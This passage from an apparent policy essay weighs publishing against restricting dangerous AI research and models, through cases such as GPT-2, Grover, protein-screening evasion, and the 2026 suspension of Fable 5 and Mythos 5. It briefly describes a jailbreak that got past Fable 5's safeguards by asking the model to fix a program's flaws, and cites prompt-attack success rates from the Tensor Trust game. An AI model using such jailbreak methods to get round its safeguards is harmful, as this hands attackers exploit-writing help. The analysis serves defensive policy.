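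Holding back the weights probably hindered the middle tier most, because its members could run a model they couldn't have trained. A state with its own AI researchers could have built something similar from the paper. OpenAI's policy therefore makes most sense if many of the likely misusers were in the middle tier and defenders could use the extra months.

The University of Washington team behind Grover, a model that generates fake news, made different assumptions. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, who interviewed team member Rowan Zellers, the team thought that malicious actors could easily build their own model and that studying the attack would help people prepare defences. On this view, the marginal readers were people working on detection rather than attackers, so the advice was to publish.

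Even so, the team withheld the larger weights from the public for several months. It published the code for building the model, but researchers had to email the team to get those weights. This simple form of managed access slightly weakens the case for full publication, since at least some defenders evidently didn't need a public release. The case would weaken further if ordinary fraudsters had been unable to train such a model from the code.

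The two Brown University students who rebuilt GPT-2 also assumed that attackers didn't need OpenAI's weights. But the students had OpenAI's paper. Shevlane and Dafoe note that many people may be able to recreate a model from a paper even though very few outside AI research could have had the original idea. The replication is good evidence that withholding weights achieves little once the method is public, but it provides almost no evidence about what would have happened if OpenAI had withheld the method too.

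One of the students, Aaron Gokaslan, also objected to the length of OpenAI's delay, pointing out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing. A month makes sense for software because its makers can often fix the flaw with a patch within weeks. There is no similar fix for the public's tendency to believe a well-written article. For a text generator, the right delay depends on what defenders will do with the time, such as building detectors, and could be zero or much longer than a month.

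Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, supported publication under opposite beliefs about harm. He first criticised OpenAI's delay, arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published its model CTRL in full, he accepted that these models carried dangers but argued that researchers needed access to guard against misuse. Evidence of serious misuse would refute only his first argument. To refute the second, a critic would have to show that the researchers who got the model didn't produce useful defences, or that they could have got it privately.

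OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. This lack of evidence fits the critics' view that few attackers were waiting for the weights, but it also fits the view that staged release worked. The largest version had been private until then, so it is hardly surprising that it hadn't appeared in criminal campaigns. OpenAI could watch online forums for interest among less skilled people, but state-backed groups seldom discuss their plans there.

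### Dangerous proteins and a checked list of readers

Microsoft's Paraphrase Project, published in *Science* in October 2025, showed that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that some software for screening DNA orders failed to recognise them. The researchers published the paper but put the sensitive data and code under managed access by giving them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit.

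Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the requests, and successful applicants sign an agreement that limits their use of the material. The researchers also sorted the data and code into tiers by how dangerous they were, so someone who needs only a summary doesn't have to receive the software.

The arrangement suits a field where most defenders are easy to identify. They are mainly DNA suppliers, makers of screening software and biosecurity specialists, and an expert committee can judge whether an applicant is one of them. The arrangement would suit the invented paper less well, because the open-source maintainers who could use it are scattered across the world and many have no employer to vouch for them.

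Figures on applicants could only partly show whether the arrangement works. A high refusal rate might mean that IBBIS had stopped many attackers, or that it had turned away many legitimate researchers from little-known institutions. An attacker who saw the form and gave up would not appear in the figures. The arrangement would also offer little protection if people could easily recreate the withheld material with publicly available protein-design tools. In that case, the best advice would be to work on improving the screening software instead.

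### Narrow and broad access to cyber models

Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed in April 2026 about access to models, not papers, but their assumptions about marginal users resemble the assumptions people make about readers.

Anthropic limited Mythos to the members of Project Glasswing. OpenAI opened its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to vetted government bodies, from federal agencies to local offices, and gave them versions of its models with fewer guardrails. In the CNN report *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, Gold quotes Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, as saying that help should not go only to "the Fortune 50 or the biggest fanciest companies". According to Gold, Anthropic held that a slower, more cautious approach was necessary to slow an AI arms race with hackers.

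Baker's advice makes sense if most of the additional users are small defenders who would otherwise have nothing comparable, and if OpenAI's checks keep attackers out. Anthropic's makes sense if a few large organisations can protect most people, so that each additional member adds little protection and creates another account that someone could steal. The companies disagreed about how many users to approve, but neither recommended giving everyone an unrestricted model.

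Each position depends on something measurable in principle. If attackers often got into OpenAI's programme by lying or stealing accounts, a shorter list would be safer. If local governments with access prevented many break-ins, Anthropic's list would be too short. Mosk's study of the Glasswing firms doesn't show which position is right, because Mosk did not test what access would do for a town council.

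Mythos was also better than OpenAI's publicly known models at writing working exploits, so the same person could reasonably recommend a short list for Mythos and a longer one for a weaker model. Anthropic did something similar in June when it publicly released Fable 5, a version of its most advanced model with strong safeguards, and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for approved users.

Saxe would go further than either company did in April. He argues that developers should make their best cybersecurity abilities widely available in closed models, which run only on the developer's computers, and watch for abuse. In his view, attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on a model whose developer can see what they are doing and cut them off. If so, a monitored model's marginal users are more likely than a paper's marginal readers to be defenders, because no one monitors what readers do with a paper.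 An increase in serious attacks using closed models, despite the monitoring, would be a reason to reject his advice.

### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, so it shut off both models for everyone.

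The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular program and fix any flaws in it. Anthropic said a demonstration had revealed only a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

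The White House saw a larger danger. It acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to an unnamed source cited in Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. The presidential adviser David Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak as minor and refused to fix it.

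These accounts imply very different marginal users. If the jailbreak gave people abilities they could get nowhere else, it might have helped many attackers among Fable's users, and withdrawing the model until Anthropic fixed the flaw would have been reasonable. If GPT-5.5 or a Chinese model offered the same help, almost no attacker needed Fable. An independent laboratory could have tested which was true by giving several models the same program and comparing the results. Instead, the government gave Anthropic only verbal evidence, and the public had to rely on Anthropic's own comparison.

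Only about 200 vetted organisations had been able to use Mythos, so if a China-linked group did get access, even a short list had failed to keep it out, which would be a reason to doubt longer lists such as OpenAI's. But this is only a possibility, because Semafor could not establish which group it was or how it got in.

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. By the time SC Media reported on it, 126 people had signed, including at least 26 current and former heads of security. They argued that models of this class were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and said that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do what had alarmed the government. They also argued that the directive had taken the best models away from defenders.

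These two arguments are hard to combine. If attackers lose little because they can switch to Kimi 2.7, defenders who switch to it should lose little too. Zack Korman, a co-founder of the security company Embroidery, complained that the letter's statements contradicted each other. He added that most defenders could not have used Mythos because Project Glasswing was so exclusive.

The signatories' position could still be defended in two ways. The first is to argue that attackers can switch models more freely than defenders. Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders are bound by policy and attackers are not. A hospital may forbid its staff to use a Chinese model, while a criminal can use whichever model works best. The second is to argue that Fable was better than its rivals at work that helps only defenders. In the interview *Alex Stamos on Why the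 US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), Stamos said Fable had looked very promising for automating the teams that watch for attacks.

Stamos supported some restrictions. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that he distinguished a proof of concept, which shows that a flaw is real and can help both sides, from a complete autonomous attack, which he said only the Mythos models could build. He told Hendrix that the government should put its rules in writing and enforce them only against the ability to produce full working exploits, because finding flaws had become easy. For research papers, the equivalent would be to publish the flaw and a demonstration but withhold a tool that carries out the whole attack.

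He also expected this line to become obsolete within a year, as freely downloadable Chinese models overtook Mythos. If he is right, restricting full exploits would give defenders only a few months. That could still be worthwhile if they use the time to repair their most important software, but otherwise the restriction would be nearly worthless.

According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the Commerce Department first let selected organisations use Mythos again, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day.

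The suspension is weak evidence of how much defenders suffer when they lose a model, because it lasted less than three weeks. Stamos himself thought it lucky that Fable had been public too briefly for companies to build it into important systems. He said that withdrawing the older Opus 4.8 would have caused emergencies around the world. The harm from a restriction therefore depends partly on how long after release it comes.

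### Jaya Baloo's two arguments

Jaya Baloo, chief operating officer and head of security at Aisle, opposes restricting AI models that can help with hacking, but has set out the best case for doing so. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, she explains that the worry is about people less skilled than elite state hackers, who already have advanced abilities. A capable model can give less expert people knowledge that would otherwise take years to build up. Restrictions won't stop the most determined attackers, but they can make attacks harder and reduce how many people can quickly turn a new technique into a weapon. She compares restrictions to export controls on advanced hardware, which are imperfect but may buy time.

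This is the Goldilocks zone again, applied to access to a model instead of a paper. Baloo accepts that marginal attackers exist but argues that restrictions hurt defenders more, because the ability to write an exploit also helps people find flaws, judge their severity, fix them and investigate break-ins. Defenders are always short of time, people and tools, while attackers rarely have to worry about budgets or purchasing rules.

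Baloo thinks policymakers should ask whether the total benefit to defenders outweighs the advantage to attackers. Her example is the US government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials decide whether to disclose a newly found flaw or keep it for their own use. Her question is the right one, and the break-even ratio is meant to answer it, but she doesn't estimate either side of the ratio. She bases her answer on professional experience and on history, mainly the American export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which she says mostly delayed defenders.

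A weakness of the comparison with encryption is that a tool that writes exploits is useful to both attackers and defenders. Encryption protects whoever uses it and can't break into anyone's computer, so restrictions on it were bound to affect mainly people who wanted protection. Her other comparison, with proposals to put hacking tools under the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms exports, is closer, because security researchers use the same tools as attackers.

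Baloo advises heads of security to assume that their adversaries have capable models. That is sensible planning, because a company that assumes this wrongly has only prepared more than it needed to. But treating the assumption as an estimate of what attackers have would be a mistake, because a government that assumed every attacker already had a model would conclude that restrictions never work, whatever the evidence.

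Her argument is strongest for small companies and public institutions. They might have used AI to make up for a lack of staff, whereas large organisations can put more staff on the work if they lack the tool, so a restriction could widen the gap between them. Her advice depends most on whether AI really can make up for missing staff, and she says only that it could "theoretically" do so. If small organisations with access rarely use it, as their record with patches suggests, restrictions harm them less than she fears. Her objection would also be much weaker if programmes such as OpenAI's reached most small organisations, because the restriction would then mainly affect people who could not pass a check.

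### Describing an attack without printing it

Some compromises are meant to give defenders what they need and attackers less. For example, a paper could describe a technique without printing the technique's full text, though Chen and colleagues have not yet tested this idea.

The record of the Tensor Trust game gives a rough idea of how much leaving out the exact text of an attack might reduce harm. Attacks that players copied exactly succeeded 16.4% of the time, compared with 8.7% for texts that only resembled one they had received. If leaving out the exact text cuts the harm from a real publication in the same proportion, the harm in the example with 10,000 readers falls from $600,000 to about $318,000. Publishing the description is then better than publishing nothing if defenders keep at least 64% of their $495,000 benefit.

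The true effect could be larger or smaller. The players who used a similar text had seen a complete attack, while readers of a description would have to write one themselves, so their success rate might be lower than 8.7%. But a reader today can ask an AI model to write and test many versions. The players who copied exactly may also have been better at choosing targets, which would explain part of the difference.

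Another result suggests that people can pick up a technique without copying its exact wording. Players hardly ever reused a near miss, but they were about as likely to try something similar after a near miss as after a successful attack. In both cases, the chance was two to three percentage points higher than after an ordinary failure. Chen and colleagues infer that a near miss can point people to a kind of attack even if its exact wording isn't worth copying. A published description of an attack could also point readers to that kind of attack.

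They also suggest tools that would let owners use an attack they receive to test their new defence, but not export the attack. A research group could offer a similar service by running its attack on systems that defenders submit and returning only the results, so that defenders could still check whether their protections work. But the group would have to run the service for years and make sure that people submitted only systems they were allowed to test.

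Chen and colleagues recommend a controlled experiment in which some people see the full text of an attack, others see a summary, and others get the text after a delay. The researchers would measure how much each group repaired its systems and reused the attack. A company that receives reports of flaws from outside researchers could run such a test with its own customers. If the summary group repaired their systems nearly as often and reused the attack much less, AI researchers would have good evidence for leaving working prompts out of their papers. If the summary group's repairs slowed sharply, they would have a reason to include the prompts.

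### Disputes that a count of readers would not settle

Many arguments about publication would continue even if everyone knew exactly who the marginal readers were. To check whether a particular argument depends on who they are, one can ask each side what it would recommend if the mix of readers were the opposite of what it believes. If a side's advice would stay the same, its position rests on something other than its estimate of who the readers are.

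Sometimes people disagree about the size of the harm. Two people may agree that a paper has 100 marginal defenders for every marginal attacker, but one expects the attacker to send spam and the other expects him to shut down a power station. Whittlestone and Ovadya add that beliefs about the future matter too. If much more dangerous systems are coming soon, it may be worth practising careful release now, even with a fairly harmless model. On that view, OpenAI could have been right to hold back GPT-2 even if it overestimated the danger, because the field learned something about careful release. Critics could reply that a false alarm makes people less willing to listen to later warnings.

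Others disagree about whether a fix exists. Baloo is thinking of software, where defenders who understand an attack can usually do something about it. Shevlane and Dafoe are thinking partly of cases like one from 2019, when criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the phone. Even a good detector of fake voices might require listening to everyone's calls, and it would sometimes flag genuine calls. Baloo could expect a paper on voice cloning and a paper on software flaws to draw the same mix of defenders and attackers, and still reasonably recommend publishing only the one on software flaws.

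The hardest disputes are about whom to trust with controlling access. Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that restricting research can concentrate power in a few wealthy groups and nations, and that laboratories might use the danger of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. Baker said her own company, OpenAI, shouldn't be the only one to decide who gets its tools. OpenAI evidently didn't want the government to decide alone either. When the White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners, the company said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

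Saxe's support for more freely downloadable American models also rests largely on trust. He accepts that they can make attackers more capable, but thinks it would be much more dangerous for democratic countries to run their computer systems on models that China indirectly controls. He probably wouldn't change his mind if attackers turned out to be a larger share of users than he supposed, but he might if there were evidence that companies could run Chinese models safely.

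Distrust can also change who the marginal users are. Allied governments had seen that Washington could cut off access to American models immediately, and the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes their reactions as mixed. Stamos cited the engineer Niels Provos, who expects companies, especially outside the United States, to keep a freely downloadable model as a backup. Defenders who do this depend less on the approved list, so a later restriction would hurt them less. But the more defenders rely on such models, the more people will work on improving them, and attackers can download the improved versions too.

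Clear procedures could reduce some of this distrust. Stamos compared the directive with grounding an aircraft, where the manufacturer knows which rule it broke and what it must do before the plane can fly again. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the process to be transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Two people could agree that Fable's safeguards were too weak but disagree about the directive if one of them expected the government to use the same power next time against a safe model.
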